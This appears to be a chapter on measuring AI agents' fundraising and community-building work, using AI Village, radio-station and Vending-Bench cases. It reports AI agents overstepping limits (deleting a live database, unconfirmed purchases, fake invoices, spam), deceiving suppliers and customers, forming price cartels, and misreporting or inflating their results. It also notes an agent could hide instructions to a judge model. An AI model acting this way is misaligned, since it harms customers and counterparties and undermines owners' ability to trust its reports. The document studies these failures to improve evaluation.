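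Restoring the agent from a saved copy can cause new errors. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $400, crashes, and restarts from a copy saved before the payment. It has no record of the payment, so it may pay again. Conventional software prevents this by attaching an identifying code to each request, so that the bank can ignore a repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request afresh each time, so a code derived from the wording may not match the original. They also judged that restoring the agent would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In most of the others, the restored agent would have followed the same plan or instructions and failed in the same way.

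There is little evidence on how well agents handle errors of this kind. In 92 of those 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, and GraceBench is designed to keep agents away from payments and orders. But such errors do happen. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought something without the user's confirmation. They leave harm out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

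An evaluator could likewise exclude irreversible errors from the recovery rate and list each one with its consequences and the agent's response. The time to recovery should run until the mistake has been corrected with everyone affected. Suppose an agent emails 200 customers a price that is too low, fixes its price list within five minutes, and writes to the customers two days later. The time to recovery is two days. If 30 of them have already ordered, the shop must either honour the price or disappoint them, and the list should include that consequence too.

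## Scoring fundraising

A donation website records every gift to the cent, but the total doesn't show how much the agent achieved. Some donors would have given the same money without the agent, and others may have given to the agent's charity instead of a similar one.

### From gross receipts to counterfactual receipts

Gross receipts are the total that donors give during a campaign. Net receipts are gross receipts minus the campaign's costs, such as advertising and running the models. Receipts per agent-hour are gross receipts divided by the agents' combined working time, so four agents working for one hour count as four agent-hours. Counterfactual receipts are the gifts that donors would not otherwise have made to any comparable cause. If an agent persuades someone to give $50 to one malaria charity instead of another, gross receipts rise by $50 but counterfactual receipts don't change.

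In a hypothetical campaign, four agents work for 50 hours each and raise $2,000. Running them costs $400, and donors would have given 70% of the money anyway.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gross receipts | All gifts | $2,000 |
| Net receipts | $2,000 − $400 | $1,600 |
| Receipts per agent-hour | $2,000 / 200 | $10 |
| Counterfactual receipts | 30% of $2,000 | $600 |
| Counterfactual receipts after costs | $600 − $400 | $200 |

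The last figure is the best estimate of the campaign's net benefit to good causes, but it is very sensitive to the 70%. If donors would have given 60% anyway, the result doubles to $400, and at 80% it falls to zero. No donation website records this share, so someone has to estimate it.

The evaluator also has to decide which causes are comparable. If a donor gives to a malaria charity instead of an opera house, some people would count the whole gift as a gain and others would count none of it.

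### AI Village's two fundraisers

AI Village has given its agents a fundraising goal twice, a year apart. In April 2025, it asked four agents to choose a charity together and raise as much as they could. The agents were initially Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o, but the organisers later replaced all but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the agents raised $1,984, of which $1,481 was for Helen Keller International and $503 for Malaria Consortium.

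Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of this money. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent a press release and answered questions from the public. The other agents achieved less. For example, GPT-4o kept pausing itself, and Reddit suspended o1's account for being a bot. Viewers sometimes helped the agents through the group chat, but they also persuaded agents to watch cat videos and teach maths in Spanish.

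The second fundraiser, in April 2026, began with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team listed in *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, a post by one of the agents (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined near the end. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders and raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. They produced much more material than the first team, including a 29-page website, two videos, a trivia game and a memory game about medical supplies.

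| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross receipts | $1,984 | $510 |
| Hours the Village ran | 66 | About 60 |
| Receipts per hour | $30 | About $8.50 |
| Could viewers join the chat? | Yes | No |
| Could agents contact strangers? | Yes | Only with approval |

The 2026 hours are an estimate. The organisers aimed for a similar number of hours in both years, and judging by the Village's day numbers, the agents appear to have spent 15 weekdays on the goal, at four hours a day. The 2025 figure of 66 "agent hours" comes from AI Digest's timeline. The timeline also lists 44 agent hours for a later goal, which a larger group of agents worked on for four hours a day over 11 days, so the term evidently means the hours the Village ran, not each agent's time. The first team had four agents, so it raised about $7.50 per agent-hour as defined above. The second team raised about $2.

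Neither figure includes costs. In 2025, the organisers put the cost of running the models and their computers at about $3,700 a month, not counting developers' time, so the first fundraiser cost more than it raised. The organisers wanted to find out what the agents could do, not to raise money cheaply, so this loss doesn't mean the experiment failed.

The agents also misjudged how well they were doing. In *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, gemini-3-1-pro announced that they had beaten the previous year's total with $235 from six supporters. They had taken the $232 from a page by one of the 2025 agents. The following week, an organiser told them the real total, and gemini-3-1-pro (2026) published a correction, *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*

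The agents' final total of $510 was 220% of their mistaken benchmark, 26% of the real one, and about 10% of the $5,000 goal on their donation page. As with Project Vend's sales targets, the percentage depends on the target chosen.

### Why did the second team raise less?

In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to the audience. In 2025, most of the money came from people watching the experiment, and fewer people were excited to follow it in 2026. One reason is that viewers could no longer join the chat and help the agents. Another is that many people now use AI agents at work, so a fundraiser run by AI is less of a novelty.

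The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. They had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the Village on social networks built for AI, and they kept posting there. One gift did come jointly from a Claude agent and the person it works for, but an AI agent usually has to persuade a human before it can donate anything.

A change in the rules probably contributed too. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) reports that an organiser told the agents not to contact people who hadn't asked to hear from them, or to post on websites that hadn't shown interest. The agent cancelled one planned appeal and turned to sites that welcome AI. Later, the agents could ask for permission, but they needed it for every piece of outreach (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026, *$320 Raised for MSF!*). A software fault also lost the first day's requests.

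The organisers had good reason for the rule. Tekofsky reports that during two other goals in 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing made-up claims, for instance about partnerships with charities. Agents willing to send such emails for a fundraiser might well raise more money, and so score higher if the score were based only on the amount raised.

### Does less money mean worse fundraisers?

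Someone who sees only the two totals might conclude that the 2026 agents were worse at fundraising. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The 2026 agents raised less money.
2. They had about as much time.
3. They had similar access to people who might donate.
4. The difference is too large to be due to luck.

The first premise is true, the second seems roughly true, and the third is false. The 2025 agents had a larger and more enthusiastic audience, could talk to it directly, and were freer to approach strangers. A human fundraiser who lost all three advantages would probably raise less too.

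The fourth premise is doubtful. The 17 donors in 2026 gave $30 each on average, so a single $1,500 donation would have put the second team ahead. The early results were also fairly close. The first team had raised $300 after about a week, according to Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village*, and the second had raised $235 by 10 April, also after about a week. Most of the gap opened later, possibly because the first team's audience kept growing while the second team quickly ran out of fans, but the totals alone can't confirm this.

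None of this shows that the 2026 agents were better fundraisers, and the totals don't show which team was better. Tekofsky thinks it obvious that the 2025 models were not better, and points to the websites, the video and a quiz as signs of progress. These are good evidence that the newer models are more capable in general, but weaker evidence that they are better at persuading people to give. The agents also seem partly to blame for their low total, because the outreach rule limited where they could post but didn't stop them from checking the $232.

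Even an exact figure for counterfactual receipts wouldn't measure the agents' skill, because it covers everything the experiment added, including its novelty. A viewer who never gives to charity might donate $20 because AI agents are fun to watch. The whole $20 would be counterfactual, but almost any agents might have received it. Several messages on the 2026 donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (Claude Opus 46 Model, 2026), suggest that donors gave for this kind of reason. One calls the agents "the trailblazers of a great experiment". To measure skill, an evaluator has to compare the agents with other fundraisers who have the same audience, or with a plain donation page that nobody promotes.

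### Cost ratios, repeat donors and giving multipliers

Charities have the same difficulty judging their own fundraising. They often measure the cost per dollar raised, which is a campaign's costs divided by its gross receipts. In the invented campaign, that is $400 / $2,000, or 20 cents. For AI Village in 2025, it was at least $1.86. The measure is easy to calculate, but it treats every gift as a result of the campaign. The invented campaign spent 67 cents per dollar of counterfactual receipts.

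The cost per dollar also leaves out donors' later gifts. A campaign that attracts new donors can look expensive at first and pay for itself over several years. Charities also track donor retention, the share of one year's donors who give again the next year. If 20 people gave to an agent's campaign last year and 8 of them gave again this year, retention is 40%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to improve donor retention in 2025 by writing a thank-you email, because thanking donors makes them more likely to give again, but it made up the email address. Retention would be hard to calculate for AI Village because the two campaigns supported different charities through different websites. High retention also doesn't show that the fundraiser caused the gifts, since loyal donors may be the most likely to give without being asked.

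Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge 10% of their income to charity, tries to estimate the counterfactual directly. Its giving multiplier is the money it caused people to give to highly effective charities, divided by what it spent. Its *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* puts the multiplier at 6. For 2025, its *Understanding and improving our impact is core to our work* estimates that the organisation caused $16 million in donations at a cost of $2.3 million, a multiplier of about 7. The invented campaign's multiplier is $600 / $400, or 1.5.

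These estimates depend heavily on deductions. Giving What We Can expects that the average person who takes its pledge will donate $100,000 before retiring, but it credits itself with only about $15,000. It deducts the rest because money given later may be worth less, some of the money goes to less effective charities, and some people would have given anyway.

The deduction for gifts people would have made anyway relies on donors' own accounts, and a few large gifts can dominate it. For example, suppose 13 people gave the $2,000 in the invented campaign. One gave $1,400 and would have done so anyway, while the other 12 gave $50 each and would otherwise have given nothing. If the evaluator surveys all 13, 92% will say the agent caused their gift, but their gifts make up only 30% of the money. The evaluator should therefore weight each answer by the size of the gift.

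Giving What We Can handles this problem cautiously. It surveyed its largest donors outside the pledge, and they said it had not influenced their giving. Its *Non-pledge donations 2023–2024* therefore leaves out any year in which such a donor gave more than $140,000, the smallest amount given by any donor in that survey. This probably excludes some money that Giving What We Can did influence, but counting all of these large donations would be a worse mistake.

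Survey respondents may not know what they would have done, or may give the answer they think the charity wants. Giving What We Can also evaluates itself, although it publishes its reasoning. An agent's owner could follow a similar procedure. Whitfield's *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1* (2025) offers other organisations a framework for estimating their own multipliers.

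### What happens when chance decides who gets an appeal

In a randomised experiment, the evaluator sends an appeal to some people, chosen at random, and compares how much they give with how much everyone else gives. This doesn't require donors to imagine what they would have done without the appeal.

Adena and Hager (2020), in *Does online fundraising increase charitable giving?*, tested Facebook video adverts for the charity Save the Children across almost all of Germany. They sorted 7,686 postal codes into blocks of six with similar potential for donations. In each block, they randomly chose four areas to receive the adverts for 14 days in November 2017 and two to receive none. They then counted all donations to the charity up to the end of the year, including those from people who never clicked on an advert.

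The adverts raised donations by an estimated €17.65 per million inhabitants per day, compared with an average of €129.30 in the areas without adverts. Over 52 million people and 52 days, the increase comes to about €48,000, or a short-run return of €1.45 for each euro spent. Adena and Hager expect the return to reach €2.53 in the long run, because some new donors will give again.

Even an experiment of this size leaves a lot of uncertainty about how much money the adverts raised. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −€1 to €37, or a return of between −€0.10 and €3.00 per euro spent. The evidence that the adverts increased the number of gifts is much stronger. Gift sizes vary so much that a few large gifts can hide a real effect on the total or create the appearance of one.

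A harder problem is that other charities may have lost money. Adena and Hager estimate that online donations to 23 similar charities fell by €25 to €59 per million inhabitants per day in the areas with adverts, depending on the method. Both estimates are larger than Save the Children's gain, but they are so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The campaign was probably profitable for Save the Children, but if the other 23 charities count as comparable causes, it may have raised no extra money overall.

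In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) found a different pattern in donations around major appeals. The charities making the appeals received more money and didn't lose it later. Other charities also received more at first but less later, because donors had given to them earlier than they otherwise would have. An evaluator who stopped counting too soon would mistake those early gifts for extra ones. Estimating counterfactual receipts therefore seems to require following donors' giving to several charities for at least a few months.

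Clicks are a poor substitute for measuring donations. Adena and Hager tested two videos, one meant to arouse empathy and one about the charity's effectiveness. The empathy video got about 8% more clicks per impression, but donations did not clearly differ by the end of the year. An agent that used clicks to choose between two appeals could easily pick the wrong one.

### Testing a fundraising agent

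Some of these methods would work for an agent with little change. Random assignment is the most informative, but it needs a list of people the agent may contact. This could be a charity's mailing list, so that the agent doesn't send spam.

In a hypothetical example, the list has 1,000 names. The evaluator randomly picks 500 people for the agent to write to, and nobody writes to the rest. In the first group, 40 people give $50 each, or $2,000 in total. In the second, 28 people give $50 each, or $1,400. The agent's counterfactual receipts are the $600 difference, because donors would have given the other $1,400, or 70% of the money, anyway.

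However, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's effect runs from about 4 fewer gifts to 28 more, so the appeal may have had no effect. With 4,000 names and the same rates of giving, the agent would produce 48 extra gifts, with an interval from about 17 to 79. That would be convincing evidence that the appeal had some effect, but the estimate of its size would still be rough. AI Village's 17 donors are far too few for this kind of analysis.

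The same method can compare two agents. If AI Village had divided one mailing list at random between the old models and the new ones, in the same month and under the same rules, both teams would have had similar audiences. A third group could have received a standard appeal written by a person. If all three appeals had raised the same amount, donors would probably have been responding to the reminder to give, not to anything special in the agents' writing.

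Random assignment works less well for public posts, because anyone can read them. An agent with an advertising budget could advertise only in randomly chosen areas, as Adena and Hager did. But their results imply that the campaign cost about €33,000, many times more than either AI Village team raised.

Separate donation links are an easier option. The agent could put one link on the website where people watch the experiment and another in messages to strangers. Nobody has published how much each group gave, but suppose viewers gave $1,800 of the 2025 total and $300 of the 2026 total. Strangers would then have given $184 in 2025 and $210 in 2026, putting the second team slightly ahead on that measure. The links can't show who would have given anyway, and some people will see an appeal in one place and donate through the other link. Still, separate links would have tested the organisers' explanation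 that most of the difference between the two years came from viewers.

The evaluator can also ask donors why they gave, which the organisers of the 2025 fundraiser said they hadn't done. A short form after each donation could ask how the donor heard of the campaign, and whether they would otherwise have given the money to the same charity, to another one or to none. Someone other than the agent should send the form and collect the answers, partly because people may be kinder to an agent they enjoy watching. The evaluator could write again a year later to ask whether they had donated since. This requires collecting donors' real addresses, with their permission, when they give, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thank-you email shows.

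## Scoring community building

Community building has no equivalent of a fundraising total, which can itself be hard to interpret. A forum's software counts accounts and messages, but it doesn't record friendships. People also disagree about what a community is. The sociologist George Hillery collected 94 definitions in 1955, and a newsletter with 10,000 silent readers would meet some definitions and fail others. Evaluators also have to wait months after the run to learn whether the group lasts.

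### Reach, activity, relations and durability

Suppose an owner asks an agent to build a community of board game players in one town. The owner could measure at least four qualities.

| Quality | Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people has the agent attracted? | Followers, sign-ups or people at a meet-up |
| Activity | How much is going on? | Posts, messages or events per week |
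| Relations | Do members deal with one another? | Replies from one member to another, leaving out the agent |
| Durability | Who is still there later? | Share of members still active months after the agent leaves |

An agent can produce activity by itself and can buy followers, but getting two strangers to keep talking after the agent has gone is much harder. Relationships between members and the group's durability are therefore usually better evidence of a community than activity or follower counts. But not every group needs to last, so an organiser who brings people together to clean up a park hasn't failed if the group then disbands.

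### The 187,270 comments

During its 2026 fundraiser, AI Village's Claude Opus agent joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for AI agents. Tekofsky reports that the site had 37 writers, 3,366 posts and 187,460 comments, and that Opus wrote 187,270 of the comments.

Opus wrote nearly all the comments on ClawPrint, so the average of 56 per post overstates how active the community was. The other members wrote 190 comments, or about one for every 18 posts. Some of those may be replies to Opus, so the other members may have interacted even less with one another. If Opus wrote all its comments during the roughly 60 hours that the Village ran for the fundraiser, it averaged 52 a minute, which suggests it used a script.

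Counting the number of different commenters each week would be safer, because Opus would add only one to the count however much it wrote. But an agent could still inflate the count by opening more accounts. The evaluator also has to decide before the run whether AI members count. On a site built for AI agents they are the intended members, but the owner of the board game group presumably wants human members.

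### Two events in San Francisco

AI Village's agents have organised several in-person gatherings, including a park cleanup and two events in San Francisco. In 2025 they chose the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 people came to Dolores Park on 18 June. *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), an AI Digest summary written by a Claude model, puts attendance at about 25. This small difference shows that even a head count needs a named person to do it.

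The agents wrote the story and made the slides, website and sign-up form. One of them found a volunteer host, Larissa Schiavo, through Twitter. But they sent only eight emails to venues in 26 days, and the organisers eventually told them to stop looking and pick a park. The organisers also provided someone to stream the event, and viewers taught the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory.

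Attendees got free pizza because people from a nearby group offered their leftovers while the agents were trying to place an order. Someone reading only the agents' log could easily have credited the agents with the food.

At the San Francisco event in June 2026, people did more of the work. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), also summarised by a Claude model, reports that the organisers assigned Schiavo to help. She found the venue, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and hosted the evening. The agents planned the programme and built games and web pages for the guests. AI Digest's newsletter also advertised the event. More than 70 people said they would come, but only 15 did.

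Sign-ups were a poor guide to attendance at both events. Two days before the 2025 event, the agents had only eight sign-ups, but nearly three times that many people came. In 2026, fewer than a quarter of those who signed up came.

The 2026 event also had an online guestbook, and AI Digest describes its first 15 entries as seeded by agents. The 16th was from a well-wisher in Europe. One earlier entry, an anonymous "wow, a bird", may also have come from a visitor, so only one or two of the 16 entries came from people. Guests also submitted 13 pieces of their own, including a haiku, to a digital wall, which is a better sign of engagement. One guest told the agents that the event felt like a "generic AI creativity lab", which attendance figures would not have shown.

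The best evidence that the community lasted may be that Schiavo, who volunteered in 2025, was still involved a year later. Comparing the two guest lists would show how many others came back.

Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that the agents run for 20 hours a week and that the organisers typically send one to four steering messages a week. That intervention rate is low, but it wouldn't include Schiavo's shopping trips. For a community, the evaluator should also record how many hours people contribute and what they do, because the agent may depend on those people for the parts that members value most.

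### Audiences for a puzzle, a blog and a video channel

In November 2025, the agents had two weeks to create a popular daily puzzle. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* reports that the agents sent 120 to 150 emails and ended with 25 visitors, who stayed for just under three minutes on average. The summary presents a 29% click-through rate on emails to healthcare organisations as a strong result, compared with 1% to 5% for the industry. But that is a percentage of a small number of emails, and 25 visitors are too few to make the game popular.

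Tiled Words, a successful daily puzzle made by a human developer, had over 36,000 visitors in its first month, according to Paul Makes Websites' *A Puzzle a Day*. Of these, 300 (less than 1%) completed every puzzle. At that rate, the agents' 25 visitors would be unlikely to include even one such regular player. The comparison is rough because the two games had different launches, but it shows how many visitors a daily game may need before it has a core of regular players.

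Outreach can also burden people who never join. Binksmith writes that agents often overestimated how much their messages would benefit the recipients, or didn't consider it at all. An evaluator who counts the visitors that emails bring in should also count the complaints those emails cause.

For their next goal, the agents each had to start a blog and build an audience. According to AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), they left comments in 50 places on other people's sites and claimed a 100% success rate, which measured only whether they had managed to post. The blogs attracted some real readers. One, Ophira, made a memorial poem for two departing agents, and others discussed consciousness with the agents. A count of comments would miss the quality of these exchanges, and the agents reported different counts (7, 9 and 10) for the same post. Someone outside the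 run should take such counts directly from the platform, all at the same time.

In May 2026, the organisers asked the agents for one to ten videos per channel and stressed quality over quantity. AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) reports that several agents published ten on the first day. These agents had treated the upper limit as a target. The next day, an organiser told the agents that most of them had uploaded a lot of low-quality videos, which was "the opposite of what this week's goal was about". GPT-5.5 published nothing all week because it couldn't check the sound properly. A count of videos would therefore rank it last, even though it followed the instruction to put quality first.

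### Radio stations with an audience but no savings

Andon Labs gave each of its four radio agents $20 and told them to develop a personality and turn a profit. For months they had almost no listeners. Barrett Media (2026) puts their combined revenue over about six months at a few hundred dollars. After Andon Labs publicised the stations in May 2026, thousands of listeners arrived. Shimabukuro (2026) gives the company's figures from the launch to early July. The last column divides revenue by listening time.

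| Model | Listening hours | Revenue | Revenue per listening hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | $0.24 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | $0.20 |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 | $0.14 |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 | $0.21 |

Claude's station had 41% of the listening time. Since all four stations received the same publicity, its lead is reasonable evidence that listeners preferred it. But 11,200 hours over roughly 54 days of continuous broadcasting averages only about nine listeners at a time.

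The total also doesn't show how many people came back. With an average session of 18.5 minutes, Claude's station had about 36,000 sessions. These could have come from 36,000 people who each listened once, or from fewer than 700 who listened every day. The second group would be much more like a community, but distinguishing between them requires a count of returning listeners.

Claude often acknowledged individual listeners on air, which may partly explain its lead. However, these acknowledgments connect each listener to the agent, and the listeners may have no contact with one another. If so, they would have no group to keep going if the station closed.

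The stations' finances are also fragile. Claude's station accepted $250 for an advertising slot, but Backlund and Petersson's company found that the agents spent money almost as soon as it came in, mostly on new songs. The company saw little sign of long-term investment. A popular station that saves nothing has little money to keep running once curiosity fades. To test durability, an evaluator could check months later how many early listeners remain and whether the station's income covers all its costs, including the model.

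### What existing instruments capture

Psychologists measure sense of community with questionnaires. A common theory, published by David McMillan and David Chavis in 1986, divides it into membership, influence, fulfilment of needs and shared emotional connection. On the Brief Sense of Community Scale, people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with two statements about each part. The statements cover, for example, whether they feel they belong and have a say. The ratings measure feelings that message logs can't show. An agent could inflate the average by surveying only enthusiasts, or by telling members that the group would close if the score was low.

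Open-source software projects, which volunteers often write and maintain together, also risk depending on one person. CHAOSS, a project that develops health metrics for them, uses the contributor absence factor, the smallest number of people who together make half of all contributions. This number would be five if ten members contributed equally, and it is one for ClawPrint's comments. An agent could raise it by spreading its messages over many accounts. Another common metric, how quickly newcomers get a reply, is even easier to improve because an agent can answer everyone within seconds.

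Cohort retention works like donor retention but follows people who joined at the same time, for instance by checking how many members who joined in the first week are still active in the eighth. New members can't mask departures, as they can in a count of total members. But the result depends on how "active" is defined, and an agent could raise the figure by counting anyone who opens an email. Automated members are a particular problem because they can stay active indefinitely.

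Organisations that give community-building grants can look for changes in members' lives, such as a new job or a project that two members started together, and ask how much the group contributed. This comes closest to measuring the community's value. But an agent can easily distort the results by submitting its three best stories and taking credit for things that members would have done anyway. Interviewing members chosen at random from the full membership list would give a fairer picture.

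All four instruments require knowing which accounts belong to real people. Suppose a group has 400 accounts, and the evaluator checks a random 50 with a short call. If 10 turn out to be automated, the group has an estimated 320 real people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 265 to 360. The evaluator shouldn't warn the agent, which could remove the fake accounts before the check. An unanswered call shouldn't by itself count as proof that an account is fake.

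### Scoring by independent judges and members

People can also judge a community directly. For a blind comparison of two agents, the evaluator takes a random week of discussion from each agent's group and removes names and other clues to who ran it. Independent judges then read the two samples in random order and choose the one that better fits a written definition of a good community. The judges should include people who might join such a group.

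Suppose two judges compare 40 pairs of groups and agree on 30. Their kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is 0.5, which is only moderate. One judge may prefer friendly groups and the other useful ones. If so, asking about friendliness and usefulness separately would be better than averaging their votes.

An evaluator could survey members, because they know whether they have made friends and judges see only what members write down. The survey could ask whether they would be sorry if the group ended. If 80 people receive it, 40 reply and 20 say yes, the share who said yes is 50% of those who replied but only 25% of those asked. People who have left are probably the least likely to reply, so the evaluator should report both figures and try to reach some of them.

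As with donors, someone other than the agent should run the survey, both to avoid bias and because agents can make basic mistakes in study design. In 2025, AI Village's agents designed their own experiment on human trust. AI Digest reports that the agents collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, then discovered that they had never set up the conditions they meant to compare.

### Should a language model be the judge?

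The best argument for using a model as judge is that it can apply the same instructions to all 187,460 comments, more than any person would read. The evaluator can then run it again to see whether its answers change. Models can also find specific faults. During the YouTube goal, Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed other agents' videos scene by scene, and the agents caught problems such as overlapping labels and silent endings.

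Models seem less reliable at judging whether something succeeded. A Claude model's summary, published by AI Digest, calls the 2026 fundraising effort "genuinely impressive", although it raised about a quarter of the previous year's total. Tekofsky put the drop in money in the title of her account. She also considered the agents' work more impressive than the year before, so she and the model disagree mainly about which facts matter most. But a judge who works from the agents' logs will see a lot of their effort and little of the people who ignored it. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge also rated freelance work generously.

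A judge model may also favour writing like its own. Kimi K2.6 made a video about a test in which it recognised its own writing in none of ten cases and showed no bias towards it, but so few cases are only weak evidence. Manipulation is a more serious risk because the agent writes much of what the judge reads. It could fill the forum with cheerful posts or hide instructions to the judge in them.

It seems best to have the model sort messages, for example by marking which replies are between two members and which comments respond to what a post says. People can check a random sample of its labels, and should also make the overall judgement, because the goal is a group that people value.

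### A 60-day run with a follow-up on day 150

Here is an invented scorecard for the board game community. The agent runs the community for 60 days and then leaves. The figures for messages, replies, active people and staff hours cover the 30 days before each date.

| Quality | Measure | Day 60 | Day 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Accounts | 400 | 420 |
| Reach | People at the latest meet-up | 24 | 14 |
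| Activity | All messages | 6,000 | 260 |
| Activity | Messages written by people | 900 | 260 |
| Relations | Replies from one person to another | 150 | 140 |
| Durability | Active people | 80 | 30, including 22 of the 80 |
| Human help | Hours worked by the owner's staff | 15 | 0 |

The agent seems to have left behind a small group that can run itself. Fewer people are involved, and only 22 of the 80 active on day 60 are still active, a retention rate of 27.5%, but people reply to one another nearly as often as before. Account and message totals are misleading here. The number of accounts has risen slightly even though fewer people take part, and the number of messages has fallen sharply mostly because the agent and automated accounts post less.

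Whether 27.5% is good depends on what a human organiser would have achieved in the same town. The owner could use an estimate of that to write the levels for goal attainment scaling before the run. The evaluator should turn off any messages the agent scheduled before leaving, since otherwise they would still be supporting the group on day 150. But if the agent trained two members to organise the meet-ups, that should count in its favour.

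The score should also account for what would have happened without the agent. Suppose 12 of the 22 had already been meeting in a pub to play games before the agent arrived. They would probably still be playing without it, so the agent's lasting contribution is closer to the other ten, plus the eight newcomers. It is best to ask people about this when they join, because by day 150 they may not remember who introduced them.

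An owner can get an early indication of whether the group depends on the agent, without waiting 90 days, by switching the agent off for a week during the run, much as robotics researchers measure neglect time. If replies between members fall from 35 a week to 5, the group probably isn't able to survive on its own yet, but the agent still has time to hand over some of the organising.

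## Reporting several measures together

A single number can be high for bad reasons, though it is quicker to read than a scorecard with several rows, like the one for the board game community. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished Vending-Bench 2 with an average of $8,017.59, above the previous record of $5,478.16. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it did so partly by lying to a customer about a refund, trying to coordinate prices with competitors and deceiving suppliers about its past purchases. Inc. adds that it took advantage of another player's desperate situation. The benchmark counts only money, so none of this lowered its score.

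### Misconduct in Vending-Bench

This table shows the average balances of five later models beside the conduct that Andon Labs reported for them. The details of Opus 5's invented quotes and refunds come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The balances are from runs with one agent, but some of the conduct is from Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location.

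| Model | Average balance | Lied to suppliers? | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | Kept goods that suppliers never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games and paid customers $8.54 in total |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | Made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy |
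| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | Refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in its working memory or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 met that standard when it multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that those were the prices it had been charged. In another run, it paid $1.35 per soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the rival matched that price.

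GPT-6 Astra's result shows that an agent can earn the most without lying, but good conduct doesn't guarantee high earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, although it still joined price cartels. The model earned much less than Opus 4.7 and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson links the drop in earnings to Anthropic removing some training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, Opus 4.8 didn't earn less simply because it was more honest.

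Counts of misconduct also need a denominator. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that, in a separate set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents. But the share of its emails in which it tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's, so the number of emails explains only part of the difference.

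Measures of conduct can conflict. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. These would count as broken commitments, but a truce between sellers usually keeps prices high, so customers gain when it ends. An agent that stuck to a cartel would score better on commitments kept than one that broke it.

Some agents also knew the customers were simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Petersson points out that the evaluator then can't be sure the test shows how the agent would treat a real person. This awareness doesn't explain all of the agent's behavior, because Fable 5 also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" and then considered proposing it later in the same run.

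Experiments with real people give mixed results. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, though Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. In Andon Labs' newest test with real businesses, Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, while Gemini 4 Neon made one up twice, according to Faisal. Misconduct in a simulation is therefore a good reason to watch for the same behaviour in a real shop, but how often it happens in the simulation is a poor estimate of how often it will happen in the shop.

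### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the idea, now known as Goodhart's law, applies to any target. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target.

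A proxy can also be a poor measure from the start, even if no one is trying to optimize it. The agent running Andon Labs' Stockholm café studied past sales and concluded that its opening hours were the best possible, because the café had sold nothing outside them. But the café had never been open at other hours, so its sales records could not have shown the demand then.

Other proxies work well until someone tries to increase them. A business normally invoices for work it has done, so its owner could reasonably use the amount invoiced as an early sign of income. Qwen turned to sending invoices after email providers blocked its messages, and from then on the amount invoiced measured only how many invoices it had sent.

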